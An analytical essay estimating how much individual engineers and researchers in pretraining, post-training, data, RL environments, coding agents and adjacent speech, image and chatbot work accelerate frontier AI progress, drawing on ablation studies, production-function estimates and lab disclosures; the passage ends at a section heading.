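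Extending the curves to the compute that leading developers used in 2023 gives a total saving of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. A 2020 paper had led them to make models too large for their data, and DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper corrected this. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of about 2.6. The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

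This result rests on a long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and the 2023 training runs used thousands of times more compute than the largest experiment. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, though the same two changes would still account for most of it. Epoch AI gives the result considerable weight but calls the extrapolation heroic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, says there is conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs.

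The reconstruction may also understate the gains from recent architecture work. It assumes a fixed 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which split a network into many specialised parts and run only a few of them for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

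### What growing gains mean for the people who find them

If the biggest improvements grow with compute, the developers with the most compute benefit most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress since 2012 reduces the compute needed only about 20-fold for a very small training run of 10^16 operations, compared with 3,360-fold at the 2023 frontier. A university group can therefore publish an idea that helps its own work little but helps a frontier lab a great deal. If a researcher publishes general methods, modest results on her own machines don't show that her work has no effect on the frontier.

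But most ideas don't behave this way. Many of the components in the ablations saved less than a factor of 1.5, and the benefits of some ideas shrink as models grow. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A few people therefore account for much of the acceleration from new methods, and even they may not know it until someone tests their ideas on a large cluster.

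Growing gains also affect how soon someone else would have discovered a method. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that any lab that tried it would notice. Discovering such a method early still speeds up frontier AI, but only until the advantage would have become obvious to someone else, and rapidly growing compute makes that happen sooner. A method with a small, fixed advantage can go unnoticed for much longer, though discovering it also matters less.

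Finally, measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute every year, its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A high rate of algorithmic progress is therefore weak evidence that today's algorithm researchers are speeding up AI. Some of that progress is due to the people who pay for, build and operate larger clusters, so the ablations further support 80,000 Hours in putting scale first.

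### Better data compared with better models

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which others consider the main source of progress. Millidge (2025) argues for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Epoch AI sets out his evidence. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text (written by another model), aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a great deal for it. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

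Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly documented recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the two factors would give.

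The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which text would improve a model. People who build such filters have therefore improved small models more than the people who redesigned the models. An engineer who joins the data team because it seems further from the dangerous part of a lab's work may do more to advance capabilities there.

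It is less clear that filtering helps at the frontier. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it gains a lot from the removal of poor text, while a large one may do better with everything available. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The results also depend on the choice of test. One collection that included code, patents and legal opinions did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the tests mainly measure knowledge of ordinary English prose. Programming tests would probably have favoured different text.

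Patel and Han also warn against dismissing work on model design. They think its main value was making large training runs possible. Larger runs tend to break down because the weight adjustments suddenly become enormous or the chips run out of memory, and much of this research went into preventing these failures. This benefit doesn't show up in small-scale comparisons, because small runs seldom fail in these ways.

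### How much training after pretraining adds

Researchers need a common unit to compare post-training with pretraining. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a lab would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without it. Suppose that training a finished model to use a calculator raises its test score from 60% to 70%, and that reaching 70% by pretraining alone would take five times the original compute. The calculator training then has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, even if it used almost no compute.

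Davidson, Denain and colleagues developed this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and used it to roughly estimate the gains from individual post-training techniques. Most estimates fell between 5 and 30, according to Epoch AI's summary. Even a gain of 5 is more than a year of pretraining progress at the 2.8-fold rate, so there was already some evidence against the ranking when 80,000 Hours published it. Multiplying these gains together would overstate their combined effect, however, because the separate improvements overlapped so much in the ablations.

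From late 2024, OpenAI and then other labs released reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the gain from the first of these was about as large as that from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at least on difficult science and mathematics questions.

Progress on Ho and colleagues' combined scale also sped up, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in their data was a reasoning model. The evidence that reasoning models caused the speedup is weaker than it looks, because the best-fitting date for the change is April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model came out. The method also found a change of pace 38% of the time when the researchers ran it on simulated data that had none.

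*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the chip and AI industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained base as GPT-4o. If so, all the gains between those models came from post-training. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, reports that many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and took it as a sign that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile.

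The scores below are on the 2025 scale. The last column is a rough reconstruction, made by dividing each model's lead over GPT-4o by the average k of 0.168 and converting the result into compute.

| Model | Capability score | Lead over GPT-4o | Extra compute that would give the same lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.32 | about 7× |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.51 | about 21× |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.74 | about 80× |
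| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.88 | about 190× |

The exact multiples are very uncertain. With the other values of k from the Llama models, GPT-5's multiple could be anywhere from about 80 to 1,500. The order of the models doesn't depend on k, though. On this evidence, reinforcement learning raised an existing base model well above the level GPT-4.5 reached with a new one.

The comparison still somewhat overstates the benefit of post-training. Part of reasoning models' lead comes from using far more computation for each answer, which users pay for every time. The tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where it is easy to check answers and reward correct ones. Epoch AI also thinks there is some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5's outputs, in which case some of its gain came from the pretraining team's work.

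Reinforcement learning also needs a good base model, because it can strengthen only what the model sometimes gets right. In 1,000 attempts at a type of problem, a model that succeeds once in 100 tries will produce about ten successes to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly produce none. Millidge argues that better pretraining data had made base models succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work, so he counts its success partly as a success for data. Forethought likewise suspects that reinforcement learning works poorly or not at all below a certain scale, but says that nobody has measured the relationship cleanly. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025), cited by Epoch AI, improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, which is evidence that these algorithms matter more as runs grow.

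So the 2024 ranking's low rating for post-training no longer holds for people who do reinforcement learning on a lab's flagship models. They may speed up frontier AI as much as their colleagues in pretraining, and each group's work makes the other's more valuable. The low rating still makes sense for the engineer's chatbot offer. The high rating for pretraining has held up better. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so scaling there can resume.

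### Which technical jobs stand out

Reinforcement learning has created a job that the 2024 list did not mention: building training environments. An environment is a set of practice tasks with software that checks whether the model succeeded, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. Epoch AI includes environments in the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data. If the engineer joined a small start-up that builds environments for frontier labs, she might never touch a frontier model, but almost everything she made would be used to train one. Her work would be nearly as relevant to frontier AI as a lab employee's, even if the firm called itself a data or testing company.

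The evidence suggests that a few architecture researchers have very large effects and many have small ones. A new architecture researcher will probably add little, but her small chance of finding something on the scale of the transformer may account for most of her expected acceleration. Optimisers seem to matter less. In the small-scale runs, the choice of optimiser reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the benefit didn't grow with compute. However, those runs tested older optimisers. Millidge notes that a newer one, Muon, is beginning to displace the standard choice, and that large labs have become more willing to change their architectures.

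The measurements can miss some infrastructure work completely. In low-precision training, chips store numbers with fewer digits so that they can calculate faster. Suppose a team uses this to double the number of operations its chips perform per second without hurting the model. Training still takes the same number of operations, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1, which means no gain, even though the lab can now run twice as much training in the same month. The measurements can also miss the work of engineers who keep thousands of chips working together or rewrite the code that moves data inside each chip. Someone choosing between a model-design team and a low-precision team therefore can't use these experiments to argue that the low-precision job is harmless.

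A larger gap is that outsiders can test only what labs have made public. Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations only up to 2023, and Patel and Han used open recipes and text. The best current methods may resemble these or depend on something no outsider has seen. People inside a lab can run the same comparisons on its real models, at sizes no university can afford. An applicant can't ask for those results, but she can ask which of the team's recent changes went into the full-scale model and whether removing them would still make a noticeable difference.

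## How much one more researcher or engineer speeds up a frontier lab

The 39-minute estimate for the engineer on the pretraining team was based on an assumed elasticity of 0.5 and an assumed share of 1 in 10,000. Better estimates of both numbers have to account for chips as well as people. Testing a promising change to a model requires training models with and without it, so a lab with more ideas than its chips can test gains little from one more person with ideas.

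### Staff and experiments

A production function is a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

> F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute a lab uses for experiments, L is research labour, and γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is zero, the lab needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra compute add nothing. If σ is above 1, a lab short of chips can make up for much of the shortage with people who design each experiment more carefully.

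F doesn't account for researchers duplicating each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect under the name "stepping on toes".

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year, with estimates of headcount, average pay, the rental price of chips and research compute. If labs buy much more compute per employee when staff become relatively expensive, compute and staff are easy to substitute for each other.

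The first version of the model counts raw compute. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages over the decade, and labs moved so strongly towards compute that σ was estimated at 2.58. The second version counts experiments close in size to a frontier model. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, yet labs didn't move towards staff, which gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

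How much one more researcher or engineer speeds up a frontier lab depends on whether tests on small models predict what will happen in large ones. If they do, clever people can get a lot out of limited compute, but if an idea needs a test near full size, they have to wait their turn for the compute.

The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run never changes in the data. Whitfill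 and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their first estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently.

### Why the disagreement matters little for one person

The value of σ hardly affects how much one more engineer speeds up a lab, though it matters greatly if AI multiplies the lab's research labour by hundreds. If a lab spends its money efficiently, 1% more of any input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of total cost, whatever σ is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

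The table uses the formula with that share to show research effort as a multiple of its current level when staffing changes but compute doesn't. It uses 0.1 in place of the negative estimate.

| Research labour | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 1% more | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| Twice as much | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 900 times as much | 1.05 | 9.7 | 157 |

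The engineer belongs in the second row. Her elasticity is about a third if colleagues never duplicate each other's work, and about a sixth if they duplicate so much of it that doubling both staff and compute speeds up progress by only 41%. Both are below the 0.5 in the worked example.

Labs can't always get the mix of staff and compute they want. If chips are rationed, a lab has more people than it would choose for its compute, so one more person adds less than you would estimate from the cost share. If good researchers are scarce at any salary, one more adds more than that estimate.

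The same arithmetic suggests a larger effect for people who help a lab get more out of its compute. An engineer who lets her lab run 1% more experiments on the same chips raises research effort by about 0.67%, as much as 2% more staff would. At a lab with 2,500 researchers, she would contribute as much as 50 average colleagues. Work on low-precision training, which the compute-equivalent measurements miss, can have this effect.

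### What five researchers expected from 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company gained 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute for experiments grew only at its usual rate. This would provide 900 times the labour. The interviewees first considered how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and then how the pace of AI progress as a whole would change.

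The researchers thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. With 900 times the labour, a 2-fold speedup implies an elasticity of 0.10, and a 20-fold speedup implies 0.44. This range fits the table's middle column much better than either outer column, so the researchers' intuitions fall between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

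These are guesses about a strange scenario from five people in the interviewers' professional networks. The implied elasticity is also an average over a vast increase. If compute is a bottleneck, the first few extra workers add more than the last few, so the figure for one engineer today should be somewhat higher. On the other hand, copies that think faster are more useful than extra people, because they finish a sequence of dependent steps sooner.

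According to the interviews, small experiments mostly require coding time, so someone who writes code quickly and well can get more of them done. Large experiments mostly require compute, and staff find most of the bugs at small scale before a large run starts. One researcher described fine-tuning as limited more by talent than by compute. An extra person on a fine-tuning or agent-scaffolding team may therefore add more than the same person on a team whose ideas need large training runs, which is another reason not to treat post-training as the safer choice.

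### How unequal people are

An elasticity describes the effect of adding average labour, but few researchers are average. Pay gives a rough idea of how much labs think individuals differ. If a lab makes about as much progress by spending an extra million dollars on a person as on chips, then a person's pay divided by the total research budget estimates the product of her elasticity and share, before any loss to duplication. If the frontier labs spend $50 billion a year on research and the engineer costs $1 million, she adds 0.002% to their research effort, compared with 0.005% in the worked example.

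In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Spread over four years, a package of that size would imply a contribution 25 times the engineer's. But labs also pay for advantages over rivals that don't speed up AI overall. A star may bring a rival's secrets, persuade friends to follow, or deprive a competitor of her work. The ratio of 25 therefore probably overstates the difference in acceleration. It could also understate it, because a lab can't predict who will make a discovery as important as the transformer, and it pays most people as though they won't make one.

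Author lists are less informative than pay. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors, while the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer lists eight. Large training runs clearly need many people, but the length of the list doesn't show how many of those authors the lab could have done without.

Nobody has measured how many departures would halve a lab's progress, but the formula gives some possibilities. The lab would have to lose 87.5% of its effective labour if σ is 1, but only 56% if σ is 0.1. If 5% of the staff supply half the effective labour, their departure would slow research by 21% with σ at 1 and by 44% with σ at 0.1. When staff and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, losing people slows a lab much more than gaining people speeds it up. With σ at 2.58, the formula implies that research would continue at about half its speed with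 no staff, so that estimate of σ can't hold for large losses.

### How long a lead lasts

The time a lab stays ahead of its competitors gives a rough limit on how much its entire staff can add to frontier progress. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led its capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

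Users see little difference between the leading labs either. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on the Arena website, according to Stanford University's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI, 2026). On a chess-style rating scale, that gap means users would prefer the top lab's answer to the fourth lab's about 53% of the time.

If a lab had never built its record-setting model, the world would typically have waited only about seven weeks for another as good. So a discovery that puts a researcher's lab six months ahead of where it would have been may bring the frontier forward by far less than six months. This limit hardly affects an average engineer, whose speedup of 39 minutes is much shorter than the wait.

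Competition also means that speeding up one lab doesn't always speed up the frontier. Suppose four equal labs have 2,500 researchers each and share nothing. The engineer is 1 in 2,500 at her own lab, but that lab has only a one in four chance of being the first to reach a given level. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000, so treating the labs as one workforce was a reasonable shortcut. Her share should be higher at the lab most likely to get there first and lower at one that rarely leads.

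The seven-week figure is a weak limit. It measures how long a model leads, and a lab can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own leading model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 on Epoch AI's index in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April. More importantly, the second lab's speed partly depends on the first, because rivals hurry when they can see somebody ahead of them and learn from what the leader releases. The first reasoning model, o1, led for about three months, but other labs might have taken much longer to build their own if OpenAI hadn't shown that the approach worked. In that case, o1 could have brought reasoning models forward by a year.

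Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed state-of-the-art closed models by an average of about four months since January 2026, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026) in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Their previous estimate was three months. If the developers of open models catch up partly by copying, then a lab's work also speeds up people outside it, and the short gap reflects spillover as well as independent progress.

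Labs may also keep some of their advantage. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, about "compute multipliers", improvements that get the same result from less compute. According to the passage, these build on each other and are hard for rivals to replicate. But every lab has reasons to believe this about itself, and the lead changes often, which suggests that rivals find multipliers of their own.

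### When AI does part of the research

Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its work AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close direction, or higher. No measured area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

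Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two problems with the 26% figure: AI systems rate work done by AI, and companies have no standard method for measuring AI's share. The figure also measures who does the work rather than how fast the lab moves, and a lab can hand over a quarter of its tasks without moving a quarter faster.

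In a staff survey, Anthropic employees reported becoming about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this as very likely an overestimate. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it was little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. That is compatible with a fourfold rise in productivity, because if labour became four times as productive and compute stayed the same, the formula with σ at 1 gives research only 1.6 times as fast.

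Another explanation is that agents speed up some steps but not others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude generates more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If coding takes 60% of a project and agents make it ten times faster, the project still takes 46% of its old time. Making coding a hundred times faster only reduces that to about 41%.

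How much AI agents change the value of one more researcher or engineer depends on which step she works on. If agents make every researcher twice as productive, her share of the total is unchanged. If she mainly writes routine code, agents can replace much of what she adds. If she reviews their work or decides which experiments deserve compute, each hour of hers may allow a lot of waiting work to proceed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. People have noticed that agents so far find the easy improvements, which leaves the harder ones to humans. Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent did more good work for people who understood the problem better. Those users weren't specifically lab researchers, but the same pattern in a lab would make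 its best people even more valuable compared with the rest.

That advantage may not last. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Mythos Preview's decisions were better than the staff's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. Tom Cunningham of METR and his coauthors study a loop in which better algorithms produce a better model, which makes research more productive, which yields better algorithms. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort produces an equal percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency. From Epoch AI's data, they calculate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by 0.065 points, so a one-point gain takes about 15% more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each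 extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even a fourfold productivity gain over that period would be only about 9% per point. They expect this figure to be rising, and they say that both the data and their model are very uncertain.

In this kind of model, if the engineer's work gets the labs to today's level 39 minutes early, they reach each later level 39 minutes early too, however steep the curve becomes, as long as the supply of staff and chips stays the same. So a small contribution today doesn't snowball into a large acceleration later, as people sometimes fear it will in such a loop.

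### Coding agents and research tools

Building coding agents used to be application work, because the agents helped businesses such as shops and banks write software. Frontier labs are now among the heaviest users of these tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying snippets out of chatbots in 2023 to using agents that write and edit whole files. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

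Suppose an engineer improves an agent that all 10,000 frontier researchers use, and each becomes 0.1% more productive. That adds as much labour as ten average researchers, so she speeds up frontier AI about ten times as much as she would on the pretraining team. An engineer in a product role could have this effect. Any money the agent earns from outside customers is a separate effect.

Agents should help most with tasks where a program can check the result using little compute, such as making inference faster, and less with designing architectures, where a check may require a large training run. Some of the easily checked tasks also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. An engineer whose tools help with steps that are hard for agents, such as choosing experiments or interpreting their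 results, may therefore add more than one who improves code generation.

Most coding start-ups are different. Labs that sell coding agents mainly use their own, so a tool built for accountants' spreadsheets or small web shops probably has very little relevance to frontier models, however good it is. The engineer can ask a prospective employer whether frontier labs use the product, whether the firm gives user data to a lab, and whether it plans to sell tools for running machine-learning experiments. If any answer is yes, her work is closer to the third job offer than the second.

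### A range for the labour terms

The elasticities from the interviews and the cost-share estimates fall between 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.25 is a sensible middle value. An average researcher's share is harder to estimate because labs don't publish how many researchers they have. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary from early 2026, puts each frontier lab's workforce in the single-digit thousands, including people who do no research. With four or five such labs, the share is probably between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000, so 1 in 10,000 can stay as the middle value.

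Assuming again that others would have done half of her work without her, her three years on the pretraining team bring frontier AI forward by about 20 minutes, with a range of 4 minutes to about an hour. Someone as productive as 100 average researchers would bring it forward by about 1.4 days. Such people exist, but few applicants have good evidence that they are among them.

These figures fall as the labs grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that frontier labs' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the workforce doubles each year, an engineer who starts as 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 40,000 by her third year, and the head start she gives the labs falls from 20 minutes to about 11. It keeps shrinking after she leaves. If staff and compute both double in the following year, the labs may need only six minutes to do what used to take eleven. A given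 share of the work therefore moves the arrival date of transformative AI more when it is done shortly before that date than when it is done years earlier.

The lower elasticity also changes the comparison with safety research. The break-even calculation used 0.5 for both fields, but Anthropic notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. If the elasticity is 0.25 at the frontier and still 0.5 in safety, the average researcher's break-even chance of moving to safety falls from 10% to 5%. For safety projects that need large experiments, the break-even chance stays closer to 10%.

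## Techniques that moved from speech, image and chatbot work into frontier models

The calculation's 1% relevance for the voice start-up was a guess. Today's language models contain several parts that researchers first built to translate sentences or recognise photographs, so the true figure may be above zero. People who work on voices, pictures or chatbots often assume that it is zero because their products have little to do with general AI.

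### Translation and speech

Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, came from machine translation. In 2014, translation networks encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network use all the source words as it translated, giving more weight to the ones that mattered for the next word. Three years later, Google researchers built a translation model that relied almost entirely on attention, and called it the transformer. It needed little change to become a language model, because continuing a text word by word is much like writing a translation. Somebody would probably have invented attention soon anyway, since Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism in 2013 to make a network imitate handwriting.

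Speech recognition contributed training data through Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text. According to Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio*, which relays a New York Times report, OpenAI ran short of reliable English text in 2021, developed Whisper to transcribe about a million hours of YouTube audio, and trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. ITC.ua adds that the company also discussed using podcasts and audiobooks, and that its president, Greg Brockman, helped collect the videos. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4* notes that YouTube's chief executive had called such transcription a "clear violation" of the site's policies days before the report appeared.

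At 150 spoken words a minute, a million hours of speech comes to 9 billion words, or roughly 12 billion tokens. That is about 4% of the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but less than 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion used for *Kimi K2* (2025), a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Transcripts may be more useful per token than web pages, since they capture how people explain things aloud. Even so, GPT-4 would probably have arrived at about the same time without Whisper. OpenAI's page on Whisper cites other large speech-recognition projects from 2021, including one with 10,000 hours of transcribed audio, so a lab that wanted transcripts had other ways to get them.

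Whisper is also weak evidence that speech start-ups speed up frontier AI, because on this account a frontier lab built it to supply text for its own language model. A start-up that sells transcription does similar work, but that work affects frontier models only if a lab uses the software or buys the transcripts.

Voice cloning works in the opposite direction. A cloning model takes a text and a sample of somebody's voice and produces a recording, so a lab that transcribed the recording would only get the same text back. Frontier labs do sell assistants that speak, though, and cloned voices could help train them to cope with more accents. Many speech generators also rely on a codec, a component that compresses sound into a short series of tokens, and a better codec could improve any general model that handles audio. So the engineer should ask whether the start-up wants her to work on a component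 like that or on making each copy sound more like the customer.

### Residual connections and diffusion

In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made an image-recognition network worse, even on pictures it had already seen in training. They added a shortcut around each small group of layers. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute, the output is x + F(x). When the layers have nothing useful to add, F(x) can shrink towards zero and x passes through unchanged. These residual connections let the team train a network with 152 layers, and the transformer's designers adopted them two years later.

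Labs are still working on the idea. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a family of open models, describes a version with several parallel shortcuts that the network mixes at every layer. Repeated mixing can make the numbers grow until training becomes unstable, so DeepSeek forces every row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to one. Kimi's July 2026 announcement of a newer model, Kimi K3, describes another version, in which each layer draws selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all equally.

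So an idea from image recognition is still used in frontier models eleven years later. However, He's team may have brought it forward by only a few months. Earlier in 2015, Rupesh Srivastava and two colleagues had published "highway networks", which have a similar but adjustable shortcut. The LSTM, the transformer's predecessor in language research, inspired their design.

Diffusion, the method behind most image generators, has had a smaller effect so far. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. A word can't be slightly noisy the way a pixel can, so text versions usually hide words instead. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Chinese researchers published in February 2025, starts with every token of its answer hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. It did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model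 of the same size. Google's Gemini Diffusion followed in May 2025 and wrote nearly 1,500 tokens a second. In Google's own tests, it roughly matched a small conventional model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, at programming, but scored about 40% on difficult science questions, compared with Flash-Lite's 57%.

Diffusion has not replaced word-by-word prediction in the leading open models of 2026. The announcements of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 describe many design changes, but not text diffusion. However, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models from November, lists a diffusion training team alongside its pretraining and post-training teams. Diffusion's speed could still make it important, because reinforcement learning uses so much computation to generate attempts.

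If text diffusion succeeds, image researchers will deserve only part of the credit. Language researchers have been training models to fill in hidden words since at least 2018, when Google published BERT. People who developed the general mathematics of diffusion may have influenced frontier AI, but someone who improved how an image generator draws hands almost certainly hasn't.

### Chatbot companies that train their own models

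Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, founded it with Daniel De Freitas in 2021 after both left Google. The company trained its own language models, and by June 2024 it was answering about 20,000 queries a second. That month it published an account of how it kept the cost of answering them down.

Most of the savings came from using less memory. While a model writes a reply, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The size of this cache limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once. Character.AI made the cache more than 20 times smaller. It let the parallel parts of each attention layer share one set of stored results (multi-query attention), restricted most layers to recent text, and shared results between neighbouring layers. The company reported that its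 serving costs had fallen 33-fold since late 2022.

DeepSeek-V4 also uses multi-query attention, along with a window over recent tokens and much heavier compression. At a million tokens, its key-value cache is about 2% of the size of a common design's. But the DeepSeek-V4 report's source for multi-query attention is a paper Shazeer wrote in 2019, while still at Google. So Character.AI's account probably gave other developers confidence that these methods work in a large public product, rather than the central idea itself.

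The bigger transfer was of people. In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers. Shazeer became a technical lead of Google's Gemini models. It is harder to say whether Character.AI sped up Gemini overall. If Shazeer had never founded the company, he might have stayed at Google and spent the three years before the deal working on its frontier models. For a younger engineer who learned to train large models at Character.AI and then followed him to Google, the company was a way into a frontier lab.

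A less famous chatbot company had a clearer effect. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Shenzhen firm that sells customer-service bots, published rotary position embedding, which rotates a model's internal representation of each token by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention can account for the distance between two tokens. Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the original experiments used hardware about as powerful as one H100, an Nvidia chip that frontier labs buy by the thousand. Su later joined Moonshot.

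So you can't tell from the words "customer-service chatbot" on a job advert whether the work will reach the frontier. Both companies trained language models themselves, so their staff had reasons to improve the transformer and could test the improvements. The firm offering the engineer a chatbot job only pays to use another company's model. She might spend a week writing instructions that stop the bot from promising refunds. Those instructions suit one client and one model, and the next model may not need them. A lab could copy the product idea, but it would learn almost nothing about training.

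### FlashAttention and Muon

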